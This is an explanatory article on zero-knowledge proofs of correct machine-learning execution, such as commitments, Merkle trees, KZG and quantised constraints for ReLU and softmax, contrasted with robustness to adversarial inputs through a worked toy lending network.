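# Proofs of correct execution in machine learning, and how they differ from robustness to adversarial inputs

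## What correct execution and robustness each promise

In machine learning, a proof of correct execution is a cryptographic proof that a result came from a stated computation. For example, it can show that an answer is the output of a particular model on a particular input, or that a model is the product of a particular training run. Robustness is a property of the model itself, and a robust model behaves acceptably even on inputs chosen to make it fail. A model can have either without the other, although people easily confuse them because discussions of both refer to guarantees and adversaries.

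Proofs of execution are in demand because most people now use machine learning on somebody else's computers. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes as typical an arrangement in which a client sends an input to a service provider and gets a prediction back. The client cannot practically repeat the computation, and the provider treats the model as a trade secret, so the client cannot directly tell a genuine prediction from one that the provider made up or took from a cheaper model. A proof of inference addresses this by showing that a fixed model produced a given output on a given input. A proof of training shows that a model results from a stated training procedure on fixed data. The survey also includes proofs of testing, which verify a reported figure such as accuracy on a declared test set.

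### The example network

A very small network is enough to show what these claims amount to. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which one might think of as an applicant's income and debts in some convenient unit, and computes two intermediate values and a score:

h₁ = ReLU(2·x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 1

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The decision is "approve" if s is positive and "refuse" otherwise. The fixed numbers in the formulas are the network's weights (strictly, its weights and biases), which training would set in a real network. At the input (3, 2), the first unit gives 2·3 − 2 = 4 and the second gives 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so h = (4, 2) and s = 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and the application is approved.

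Suppose a lender runs this network on its own machines and tells the applicant that the score is 1. An applicant who had the weights could check the score in a minute. But the lender may not want to share them, and a commercial network can have billions of weights, so in practice the applicant has to trust the lender. If the lender left out h₂ to save effort, it would report s = 4 − 1 = 3. The decision would still be "approve", and the applicant would not notice the omission.

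### Prover, verifier and what a proof has to do

In cryptography, the prover makes a claim and supplies the proof, and the verifier checks the proof. Here the lender is the prover, and the verifier might be the applicant or a regulator. The public claim is called the statement, and the private values that make it true are called the witness. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) describes a citizen who wants to show an office that their income is below $30,000, the limit for some benefit, without revealing the exact figure. The limit and the answer "yes" are public, and the income is the witness. For the example network, the statement is that the lender's network gives s = 1 on (3, 2), and the witness consists of the weights and the intermediate values (4, 2).

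ZKProof (2022), an initiative to standardise zero-knowledge proofs, requires a proof system to have three properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol. Soundness means that, however the prover behaves, the verifier has only a negligible probability of accepting a false statement. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except that the statement is true.

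The idea goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). The paper compares a proof in a book, which has to answer every possible question in advance, with a proof in a classroom, where the listeners can interrupt. Letting the verifier ask questions, and choose them at random, is very powerful. The fuller journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), shows how with an example that works with small numbers.

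The squares modulo 7 are the nonzero remainders that square numbers leave when divided by 7, which are 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7. The verifier secretly picks a number, say 2, squares it to get 4, and tosses a coin. On heads, the verifier sends 4. On tails, it first multiplies 4 by 3 to get 12, then sends the remainder, 5. The prover must name the result of the toss. If the claim is true, the prover can do this by checking whether the number it received is a square, because multiplying a square by a non-square always gives a non-square. If the claim is false, the number is equally likely to be any of the squares whichever way the coin landed, so the prover can only guess. After twenty rounds, a lying prover has about one chance in a million of having guessed right every time.

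With a modulus of 7, the verifier could check whether a number is a square without the prover's help. The protocol is useful when the modulus has several hundred digits and the verifier does not know its factors, because nobody knows a fast way to recognise squares in that case.

The same example shows why zero knowledge is the harder property to get. A verifier who follows the rules learns nothing from the prover's reply, since they already know how the coin fell. But a verifier who cheats could send a number of their own choosing, such as 42, and learn from the reply whether it is a square, which they may have had no other way to find out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore required that a verifier gain nothing even by cheating, and repaired the protocol to meet this requirement. Their test is whether the verifier, knowing only that the statement is true, could have produced a convincing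 imitation of the whole conversation alone, in which case they learn nothing more from the real one.

"Negligible" also has a technical meaning. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) defines a probability as negligible if, for every polynomial p, it eventually falls below 1/p(l) as l grows, where l is a security parameter such as the length of a key. Damgård and Nielsen add that in practice one might want a fixed bound, such as 2⁻⁵⁰, and that an asymptotic result doesn't guarantee security at the key length actually used. Strictly speaking, a "proof" is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an "argument" is sound only against a prover with realistic resources. ZKProof uses "proof" for both, as does most of the literature on machine learning, but many of the systems in that literature are arguments, so their soundness depends on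 some problem being computationally hard.

An early application to neural networks was *SafetyNets* (2017), by Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, in which a client sends a batch of inputs to an untrusted cloud server and questions the server about the results. *SafetyNets* gives the example of a server that changes the label of a handwritten digit from 4 to 5, and puts the probability that the client misses such a change below 2⁻³⁰ for practical network and batch sizes. The method offers soundness without zero knowledge, and both client and server know the network's weights. Checking the results took the client 8 to 80 times less time than running the network locally.

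### Commitments

Keeping the weights secret creates a problem that does not arise in SafetyNets. "The lender's network gives s = 1 on (3, 2)" means little if the lender can decide afterwards which network is its own. To refuse the same applicant, the lender only has to change the last −1 in the formula to −4, which lowers the score to −2, and then prove correctly that the altered network gives −2.

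The remedy is a commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Damgård and Nielsen compare it to a locked box. The prover locks the data in the box, gives the box to the verifier and keeps the key. The prover can then no longer change the data (the binding property), and the verifier cannot see it (the hiding property). A lender that published a commitment to its model's weights in January would have to prove every later score against that commitment. The lender never needs to reveal the weights, because the proof can also show that the committed weights produced the score.

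A commitment has to include some randomness. The weights of the example network are all small whole numbers, so if the commitment depended on them alone, a verifier could find them by computing the commitment for each possible combination until one matched. The prover prevents this by mixing in a long random number, which it also keeps secret.

Two parties who only exchange messages cannot have a commitment that is both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding. If a commitment to 0 hides its content even from a verifier with unlimited computing power, then some choice of the random number must make the same value a commitment to 1. Otherwise the verifier could rule out 1 by trying every random number. A prover with unlimited computing power could find that random number and claim to have committed to 1. One of the two properties must therefore depend on a limit to what the prover or the verifier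 can compute, and anyone judging a proof should know which property it is.

### Adversarial inputs and local robustness

Proofs of correct execution address distrust of the party that runs the model, whereas research on robustness is concerned with the inputs the model receives. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that changing a test image too slightly for a person to see could shift a network's prediction to almost any result the experimenters chose. Such a change is found by deliberate search rather than by adding random noise. The paper called the altered images "adversarial examples". The broader term "adversarial input" covers any input chosen to make a model fail, often a slightly altered ordinary one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example in much the same way, as a natural-looking input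 x̃, at a small distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a real input x, that is crafted to get a wrong output.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that even linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models, are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, so the problem is not specific to complex deep networks. The 2013 experiments also found that images built to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare an input on their own network, so keeping the weights secret, as zero-knowledge proofs do, does not by itself prevent such attacks.

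Security specialists call this kind of attack evasion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) sorts them by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's page about the taxonomy lists evasion alongside attacks on privacy and poisoning, which corrupts what a model learns. In the lending example, the evader is an applicant who slightly alters the figures on the form to change the decision.

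Researchers have made "does not fail under small changes" precise in several ways, and the most common is local robustness. In the version that Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, use, a classifier is locally robust at an input x₀, for a distance ε, if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ < ε, the class of x is the class of x₀.

Local robustness depends on how we measure distance. A common choice is the largest change to any single coordinate, which makes the inputs within ε of (3, 2) a square, with x₁ between 3 − ε and 3 + ε and x₂ between 2 − ε and 2 + ε. The example network is locally robust at (3, 2) if s is positive everywhere in that square, which is true when ε is small enough but not when it is larger.

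The definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "robust". It concerns one input, so a network can be robust at (3, 2) and fragile at (5, 4). It also requires only that the network's decision stay the same across the square. If "approve" is the wrong decision at (3, 2), a network that is robust there is wrong throughout the square.

Testing can refute a claim of local robustness with one counterexample, but it can hardly establish the claim because there are too many inputs to check. An image of a handwritten digit in the standard format has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only three values, there would be more than 10³⁷⁴ possible images. A robustness certificate can establish the claim, because it is a mathematical proof of local robustness for one model, one input and one distance. The proof is a chain of deductions about what the network's formulas can produce, and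 it need not involve secrets or cryptography.

### Two claims about the same network

Both promises can be made about the example network at (3, 2).

| | Correct execution | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | s = 1 at (3, 2) | "approve" at every input within ε of (3, 2) |
| Who may be dishonest | the prover, who runs the network | whoever supplies the input |
| What that person can choose | the network actually run, the reported output, the proof | any input within ε |

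*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), which presents a proof system for large language models, describes the first kind of opponent as a malicious provider. The provider may substitute another model, secretly compress the advertised one, fabricate outputs or forge proofs, and may study the verifier's whole procedure before deciding where to cheat. W denotes the committed weights and f the computation they define. The security goal is that, for a given input x, the provider has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept an output other than f_W(x). This goal does not cover where x came from or what the network would output for a slightly different input.

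Soundness and local robustness are both worst-case guarantees, stated with the words "for every", which is probably one reason people confuse them. Soundness covers everything a cheating prover might do, for a claim about a single computation. Local robustness covers every input within ε of a given input, and its definition involves no dishonest prover. Soundness also allows a tiny chance that cheating succeeds, whereas a single bad input within ε makes a claim of local robustness false.

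If a lender runs the example network faithfully on figures that an applicant has doctored, the resulting proof is valid and the verifier is right to accept it. Ghodsi and colleagues note that SafetyNets cannot catch the model's own misclassifications, and Wang puts adversarial examples outside the scope of NanoZK. Conversely, a network's robustness around (3, 2) does not stop a lender from reporting a false score of −2. A proof system can still be used to prove robustness, because "approve at every input within ε" is either true or false, and the weights that make it true can serve as a witness. Zhong and colleagues prove this kind of statement, which lets the owner of a private model convince others that it is locally robust without showing them the weights.

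## Stating the claim and committing to model and data

Before anyone can prove a claim about a model, they have to write it as an exact condition on the public values in the statement and the private values in the witness. Cryptographers call such a condition a relation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses this format to describe a wide range of existing schemes for auditing private models.

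For the lender's claim that its network gives s = 1 at (3, 2), the public values are the commitment, the input (3, 2) and the score 1. The private values are the nine numbers in the network's formulas (counting the zero bias in h₁) and the random number that the lender mixed into the commitment. The relation has two conditions:

- committing to these nine numbers with this random number gives the published commitment;
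- the network with these nine numbers gives 1 at (3, 2).

A perfectly hiding commitment could have come from any set of weights, so a witness exists for almost any score the lender might name. Luck and colleagues therefore require knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who convinces the verifier must have a valid witness, rather than one merely existing. A lender who had witnesses for both its real network and a different one would have broken the commitment's binding property.

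### Four kinds of claim

Most claims about models fit one of four relations. In each, the private values include the random numbers used to make the commitments, and the relation also requires the commitments to match the committed values.

| Claim | Public values | Private values | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| This output came from this model | architecture, input, output, commitment to the weights | weights | the architecture with these weights turns the input into the output |
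| This model scores at least so much on this dataset | architecture, audit dataset, threshold, commitment to the weights | weights | the model's error rate on the dataset is at most the threshold |
| This model results from this training | training procedure, commitments to the weights and the training data | weights, training data, random choices made in training | the procedure, run on the data, produces the weights |
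| This dataset has (or lacks) this property | the property, commitment to the dataset | dataset | the dataset has (or lacks) the property |

The error rate of a model f on n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the share for which f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. Suppose an auditor tests the example network on four past applicants. The network approves the applicants at (3, 2) and (2, 1), with scores of 1 and 2, and both repaid their loans. It refuses the applicants at (1, 3) and (4, 4), each with a score of −2, but only the one at (1, 3) defaulted. The error rate is 0.25, so the lender can prove that it is at most 0.3 but not that it is at most 0.2. The auditor learns from a proof with threshold 0.3 that the network classified at least three applicants correctly, but not which ones.

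For a fairness audit, the condition might instead limit the difference between two groups' approval rates, a measure known as demographic parity. If the applicants at (3, 2) and (4, 4) belong to one group and the other two to another, the network approves half of each group, so the difference is zero.

A proved score is of little use to customers if the provider can then serve a different model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, prevent this with a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. The provider publishes the fingerprint with a proved benchmark result, and the same fingerprint has to appear in the proof of any later answer. South and colleagues have in mind a vendor who tunes a model for safety, which makes it perform somewhat worse, then reports the safety results but serves the untuned version.

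To save time, the provider can answer immediately and produce the proof later, perhaps only if the customer challenges the answer. Such a proof shows that the committed model gives this answer to this input, but it does not strictly show that the provider ran that model at the time. However, a provider that regularly ran a different model would eventually fail a challenge.

South and colleagues also discuss how much of an evaluation to publish. A provider can release the output and proof for every test example, which lets anyone calculate the accuracy and look for problems the provider did not mention, such as worse results for some groups. But a competitor could use the outputs to train a copy of the model. The provider can instead publish a further proof that checks all the individual ones and reveals only the final score, though this takes more computation. Even the individual proofs were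 slow to produce in 2024, when proving a single step of a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes. Gong, Liu and Li, in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, cite a later system that proves inference for the much larger GPT-2 in about 25 seconds.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, an early system for image classifiers and recommender systems that can prove claims about datasets, among other uses. In its copyright audit, the prover compares numerical features extracted from the training items and the copyright holder's work to show that no item is too similar to that work. The audit cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower images. The result depends on how well the features capture what a court would regard as copying.

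A trainer could easily get around a proof about a dataset alone by committing to a harmless dataset and training on another. ZkAudit therefore starts with a proof that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Anyone can then propose a function of the data and weights, and the trainer publishes the result with a proof that it applied the function to the same committed data and weights.

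### What the statement has to fix

The same weights can give different results depending on how the provider uses them. Anything that affects the result should therefore be public or covered by a commitment.

The architecture is the set of formulas that use the weights. Suppose the lender has committed to its nine numbers, but the statement does not specify the formulas. At (1, 1), the network gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and a score of 0, which is a refusal. If the lender drops the ReLU, h₂ becomes −1 and the score rises to 1, which is an approval. The lender could prove either result against the same commitment. Systems for proving inference usually make the architecture public for this reason. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues count this as a limitation, since a provider may want to keep the architecture secret as well as the weights.

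Preprocessing turns raw data into the numbers that the model receives. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000 becomes (3, 2) if the lender divides both figures by 10,000. If the lender divides the debts by 5,000 instead, the applicant becomes (3, 4), the score falls to −3, and the lender can give a valid proof that the network refuses (3, 4). To prevent this, the statement should contain the original figures, and either the relation should include the conversion or the verifier should do it.

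With language models, the same problem arises in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number. A proof that covers only the model starts from these numbers, so a provider with a secret tokenizer could give the model a different question from the one the user asked. South and colleagues assume a public tokenizer, so the user can check the conversion.

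Language models also usually choose each word at random from a list of likely candidates. A program makes these choices from a starting number called the seed. If the provider can choose the seed after seeing the question, it can try different seeds until the model gives an answer the provider likes, then produce a valid proof that the model generated it. In the systems that Gong and colleagues consider, a committed seed fixes the random choices. This helps only if the provider commits to the seed before seeing the question or the user helps choose it.

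A claim about training must also fix the order of the data. Common training methods adjust the weights after each small batch, so a different order produces a different model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that a trainer can exploit this to change the model's behaviour on particular inputs without detection. In ZkAudit, the trainer first posts a commitment to each example, in sorted order, and then shuffles the examples using public random bits. The system can also derive these bits from the commitments. A trainer who disliked the resulting order could alter an example and start again, but would only get another random order.

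### Committing to many records with a Merkle tree

A simple way to commit is with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. The prover hashes the data together with a long random number, called a salt, and publishes the result.

This works well for data that the prover will always use as a whole. But if a lender has published a single hash of a million records, it cannot show that one particular record is among them without producing all the others. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in stages. For four records a, b, c and d, the steps are as follows:

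1. Hash each record with its own salt to get H(a), H(b), H(c) and H(d).
2. Join the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hash each pair, which gives P = H(H(a), H(b)) and Q = H(H(c), H(d)).
3. Join P and Q and hash them to get the root, R = H(P, Q), and publish R as the commitment.

To show that c is in the tree, the prover sends c and its salt, along with H(d) and P. The verifier hashes c with its salt, combines the result with H(d) to get Q, then combines P with Q and checks that the result is R. To pass off another record as c, the prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

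Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. With 2²⁰ records (just over a million), a membership proof therefore contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The hashes of all the records would take up more than 33 million bytes. The prover computes about two million hashes to build the tree, but only once.

Each proof reveals hashes of other records, such as H(d), and the salts prevent a verifier from identifying those records by guessing. The proof also reveals c. If c must stay secret, the prover can treat the record and the 20 hashes as a witness and prove in zero knowledge that they lead to the public root. This adds 21 hash computations to what the prover has to prove.

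### Polynomial commitments

Merkle trees are convenient for looking up individual records, but a proof about a computation usually concerns all the data at once. Polynomial commitments let a verifier check a large dataset by asking for a single number.

They rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. Take the three weights in the formula for s, which are 1, −1 and −1. The polynomial

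f(X) = X² − 3X + 1

has these values at X = 0, 1 and 2. If the lender changes the last weight to −4, the polynomial through the new values agrees with f at 0 and 1 but nowhere else. A verifier who asks for the value at a random point will almost certainly notice the change. Real systems use remainders modulo a very large prime instead of ordinary numbers. With a 255-bit prime and a million values, the chance of missing a change is below 2⁻²³⁰.

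The verifier must also be able to tell whether the prover's answer really comes from the committed polynomial. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis from Delft, explains how this works in a widely used scheme called KZG, after its inventors Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg:

1. In a setup phase, the organisers choose a secret number τ, publish its powers in a disguised form and destroy τ. Anyone can add the disguised values together or multiply them by known numbers, but nobody can feasibly recover τ.
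2. The prover combines the disguised powers, using the coefficients of f, to get f(τ) in disguised form. This is the commitment. In Sharma's system it takes up 48 bytes, however long the data.
3. The verifier asks for the value of f at some point, say 5, and the prover answers 11. Since f(5) = 11, the polynomial f(X) − 11 is divisible by X − 5, and the quotient is X + 2. The prover sends a commitment to the quotient.
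4. The verifier checks that f(τ) − 11 = (τ − 5)(τ + 2), using an operation called a pairing, which can test a multiplication of disguised values.

For example, if τ were 10, both sides would equal 60. If the prover had answered 12, the division would have left a remainder, so the prover would have had no quotient to commit to.

A prover who knew τ could cheat by calculating (f(τ) − 12)/(τ − 5) directly and sending it in disguised form. The scheme is therefore secure only if τ was destroyed. In practice, many people contribute to the setup in turn, and τ stays secret as long as at least one of them is honest. ZkAudit relied on a setup with more than 75 participants. Merkle trees need no such setup, and neither do some other polynomial commitments, although their proofs are longer.

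Basic KZG commitments also contain no random number, so they are binding but not hiding.

### Whether the data are authentic

A lender could invent a million loan histories, commit to them and correctly prove that it trained a network on them. The commitment would show only that the lender had not changed the records since committing to them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a complete audit also needs evidence that the input data are valid, and suggest combining ZkAudit with proofs about database queries.

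A digital signature can provide such evidence. If a credit bureau signs every record it issues, the relation can require each committed record to have a valid signature from the bureau. The lender then can't make up records, but it can still leave out the ones it doesn't like. The bureau can prevent this by signing the root of a Merkle tree of its whole dataset, which lets the lender prove that it used every record in the tree. A signature still shows only who vouches for a record, and the bureau may be mistaken.

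Sharma considers the opposite problem, in which the records are genuine but the trainer had no right to use them. A bank suspects that a financial technology company has trained a model on stolen customer records. To prove it in the usual way, the bank would have to show the records to an auditor, which might breach European data protection law. Sharma's protocol lets the auditor learn which of the bank's records the company used without seeing any of them.

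Before training starts, the bank computes a KZG commitment to each of its records and publishes one short commitment to the whole collection. The company publishes a KZG commitment to each record in its training data, and after training it proves that it carried out each step correctly. For each of the company's records, the bank then proves to the auditor whether the record is in the bank's collection. Any match is evidence of unauthorised use. The same method, applied to a list of records that customers had agreed to share, could show that a trainer had used only permitted data.

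The bank uses a zero-knowledge set because an ordinary Merkle tree offers no direct way to show that a record is absent. The set is a tree with 2¹²⁸ places, and each possible record has its own fixed place. A record is absent if its place is empty. The bank builds only the branches that lead to its own records, and fills in an empty branch when it has to prove that a record is missing.

In tests with credit card data, the protocol identified every bank record in the training set and flagged no others. But it recognises only exact copies, because changing one figure in a record produces a completely different commitment. A company that slightly altered the stolen records before training would avoid detection. The calculation also has to involve no randomness, so that the bank and the company get the same commitment for the same record, and as a result the published commitments do not properly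 hide the records.

Sharma acknowledges a more basic gap. The company commits to its data twice, by column for the proof of training and by row for the comparison with the bank's records, and the protocol does not ensure that the two versions match. A dishonest company could train on the stolen records and submit different ones for comparison. Sharma suggests adding a proof that both sets of commitments contain the same table.

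### Tying a commitment to a known model

Gong and colleagues show that a valid proof about committed weights does not establish that those weights belong to the model the provider advertises. Further evidence has to connect the commitment to that model.

A commitment to public weights is easy to check, because anyone can recompute it from the published weights. The provider only has to reveal the random number used in the commitment, or commit without one, since the weights aren't secret. Gong and colleagues exclude this case from their attack.

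If the weights are secret, the verifier has to rely on someone who has examined the model or on other proofs that use the same commitment. A trusted inspector could look at the weights, recompute the commitment and sign it. Luck and colleagues describe a less intrusive option, where an auditor who never sees the weights signs the commitment after a proof shows that the model passed an evaluation. Customers then check every answer against the signed commitment. The signature shows that the committed model passed the test, but not which named model it is. South and colleagues warn that a provider could train a model to do well on the test. The result is also unreliable if the provider saw the audit dataset before committing to its model. A proof of training can show that the weights came from a stated procedure and dataset, which is stronger evidence of the model's origin if the data are authentic.

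## Rewriting a neural network as exact arithmetic

Neural networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation. Proof systems work with exact equations between whole numbers, so the prover first has to rewrite the network in that form. Any proof is about the rewritten network, which only approximates the original.

### Arithmetic in a finite field

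A proof system turns a computation into a list of equations, called constraints, which all hold only if every step is correct. In the example network, one constraint is that the score equals h₁ − h₂ − 1. The verifier checks polynomials at random points instead of going through the whole list, much as in a polynomial commitment.

Such checks work only in a suitable number system. Modulo 8, for example, X² − 1 has four zeros (1, 3, 5 and 7), although a polynomial of degree 2 should have at most two. This does not happen modulo a prime p, where division by any number except zero is possible. The numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic done modulo p, form a finite field. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proof systems based on elliptic curves use field elements of about 256 bits, and some newer systems use 31 to 64 bits. AI chips are designed for 8-bit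 and 16-bit numbers, which is one reason proving a computation takes so much longer than running it.

Neural networks use fractions and comparisons, but a finite field has neither in the usual sense. In the integers modulo 97, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 · 51 = 102, which has remainder 5 when divided by 97. However, 51 is useless as an approximation to 2.5. The field also has no consistent notion of "greater than", since adding 1 to 96 gives 0, and ReLU depends on whether a number is positive. The prover therefore has to represent fractions as integers, keep those integers within known limits, and find another way to express functions such as ReLU.

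### The example network in integers

Quantisation replaces each real number with an integer at a fixed scale. At scale 4, a number x becomes 4x, rounded to an integer, so the input (3, 2) becomes (12, 8). The multipliers in the example network are already whole numbers and can stay as they are. The constants −3 and −1 become −12 and −4, because they have to be at the same scale as the values to which the network adds them. The two hidden units then receive these values, known as pre-activations:

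2·12 − 8 = 16

12 + 8 − 12 = 8

Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The score is 16 − 8 − 4 = 4, which stands for 4/4 = 1, as before.

The upper half of the field represents negative numbers. Modulo 97, the numbers from 0 to 48 stand for themselves by convention, and those from 49 to 96 stand for −48 to −1. For example, 95 stands for −2, because 95 + 2 = 97, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 97. Addition still works, since 5 + 95 = 100 leaves a remainder of 3, which equals 5 − 2.

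This convention fails if a value falls outside the range from −48 to 48. An applicant with an income of $80,000 and debts of $20,000 has the input (8, 2), or (32, 8) at scale 4. The first pre-activation is 2·32 − 8 = 56, which wraps around to −41, so ReLU turns it into 0. The second pre-activation is 28, so the score is 0 − 28 − 4 = −32, or −8 after dividing by the scale. The output is therefore a refusal, although the true score is 6.

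A larger prime makes such accidents less likely, but a dishonest prover could still use out-of-range values on purpose. Proof systems therefore include range checks, constraints that require a value to lie in a stated interval. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that without these checks, values that have wrapped around the field can satisfy the same equations as the correct ones.

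Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) note in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* that the product of two integers wider than 16 bits can be too large for a small (31-bit) field. The prover then has to split each integer across several field elements, which makes the proof take considerably more computation.

### Rescaling

The weights of a real network are mostly fractions, so they need a scale as well. Multiplying two numbers also multiplies their scales, so the product of two numbers at scale 4 is at scale 16, and multiplying it by a third number at scale 4 brings the scale to 64. *Bionetta* (2025), a technical report from Rarimo and Distributed Lab on a proof system for mobile devices, gives the example of raising a number with 80 binary digits after the point to the fifth power. The result would have 400 digits after the point, more than a 254-bit field can hold. The prover therefore has to bring values back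 to a smaller scale at regular intervals.

This means dividing and rounding, which field arithmetic cannot do directly. The prover does the division separately and supplies the answer, which the proof checks by multiplication. To move a number q_x from scale S_x to scale S_z, Zhong and colleagues use the rule

S_z·q_x = S_x·q_z + r, with r at least 0 and below S_x.

Here q_z is the rescaled number and r is the remainder. Suppose a layer produces 37 at scale 16, which stands for 2.3125, and the next layer needs scale 4. Then 4·37 = 148 = 16·9 + 4, so q_z = 9 and r = 4. At scale 4, 9 stands for 2.25, so rounding has lost 0.0625. The rule always rounds down, so −37 becomes −10, not −9.

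Without the range check on r, the prover could choose any result. For example, using the prime 1,009 (97 is too small here), a prover who wants 37 to become 20 sets r = 148 − 16·20 = −172, which is 837 modulo 1,009. The equation holds, and the network continues with 5 in place of 2.25. By doing this at the right places, a lender could give an applicant almost any score. The range check prevents this because 837 is not between 0 and 15.

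The rescaled number also needs a range check. With r = 5 and q_z = 72, the right-hand side is 16·72 + 5 = 1,157, which equals 148 modulo 1,009. The remainder is within its limits, but 72 stands for 18, which is the wrong value. Requiring q_z to lie between −30 and 30 as well leaves only the correct solution.

Range checks make up a large part of many proofs. Xue and colleagues studied ezkl and zkml, two widely used tools that convert trained networks into constraints. Both tools add checks to each operation separately, so they often check the same value more than once. Xue and colleagues removed the checks that followed from other constraints, which eliminated a quarter of all constraints on average and almost half in one case. Average proving time fell by a third.

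Removing checks is risky, however. Suppose x + y = 10 and both x and y must lie between 0 and 10. Each range check follows from the other and the equation, so removing one is safe, but removing both would allow x = 50 and y = −40. Xue and colleagues point out that missing constraints have already let attackers forge transactions in deployed proof systems.

### ReLU and other non-linear functions

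Additions and multiplications translate directly into constraints, but a network made only of additions and multiplications by fixed weights could compute only what a single layer can. Networks therefore also use non-linear functions. Besides ReLU, language models commonly use GELU and SiLU, which are smooth variants of ReLU, as well as softmax and normalisation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, identifies these functions and the representation of numbers as the source of many of the largest overheads in proving.

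Some early systems avoided the difficulty by replacing ReLU with squaring or another polynomial. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) observes that this produces a different kind of network, which may not work as well. Newer systems generally keep the original function and check its result in one of the following ways.

One way to express ReLU in exact arithmetic is to split a number into bits. Suppose a range check has shown that a pre-activation lies between −32 and 31. Adding 32 gives a number between 0 and 63, which can be written with six binary digits, and the first digit is 1 exactly when the pre-activation is zero or more. For 8, the sum is 40, or 101000 in binary, and for −4 it is 28, or 011100. The prover supplies the digits, and the proof shows that, weighted by powers of two, they add up to the pre-activation plus 32. It also shows that each digit b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which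 is true only of 0 and 1. Multiplying the pre-activation by the first digit then gives the output of ReLU.

Bionetta splits whole 254-bit field elements into binary digits, so each ReLU takes 255 constraints. But once the digits are available, rescaling adds no constraints, because dropping the last digits of a binary number divides it by a power of two and rounds down. For example, 37 is 100101 in binary, and dropping the last two digits leaves 1001, which is 9.

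The prover can also supply hints that are easier to check than to compute. For ReLU, Sun and colleagues use the absolute value a of the pre-activation z and a sign bit b, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The proof checks that z = a(2b − 1), and the output is a·b. If z = −4, the hints are a = 4 and b = 0, and the output is 0. Range checks are again essential. Without them, a prover working modulo 97, where −4 is the same as 93, could supply a = 93 and b = 1, and −4 would pass through ReLU unchanged.

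The most flexible method is a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs. A table for ReLU would include (−4, 0) and (8, 8). The prover uses a separate protocol, called a lookup argument, to show that every pair it used is in the table without revealing which pairs they were. The verifier also has to know that the table is correct, because a prover who could choose its contents could choose what the function does. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the verifier recomputes the table.

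Tables work for any function of one number, including GELU and SiLU. Softmax is harder because it depends on a whole list of numbers. It turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Adding the same amount to every score does not change the result of softmax, so the prover can first shift the scores until none is positive, which keeps every exponential between 0 and 1. A single table covering all possible scores would still be very large. Liang and colleagues split each score into digits and use a small table for each digit, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For example, e^(−3.7) = e^(−3) · e^(−0.7), so two tables with ten entries each can replace one with a hundred. For the division, the prover in Wang's NanoZK supplies the quotient as a hint, and the proof checks it by multiplying it by the divisor.

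Normalisation keeps the values inside a network at a similar size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides every number in a list by the square root of the average of their squares. Squaring and adding are ordinary arithmetic, so the proof needs a table only for the inverse square root, 1/√v, and one lookup is enough for a list of any length. An older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the numbers from each one, which adds little work to the proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) keeps the table smaller by storing fewer points, drawing straight lines between them, and adding checks on the interpolation.

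### Constraints and accuracy

The methods differ in how many constraints they need and in whether they add errors beyond those from quantisation.

| Method | Constraints for each value | Additional error |
|---|---|---|
| single bits (*Bionetta*) | 255 | none for ReLU |
| groups of 8 bits, checked with a table (*Bionetta*) | about 32, plus about 500 shared by all values | none for ReLU |
| sign and absolute value (Sun and colleagues) | a few equations and a range check | none for ReLU |
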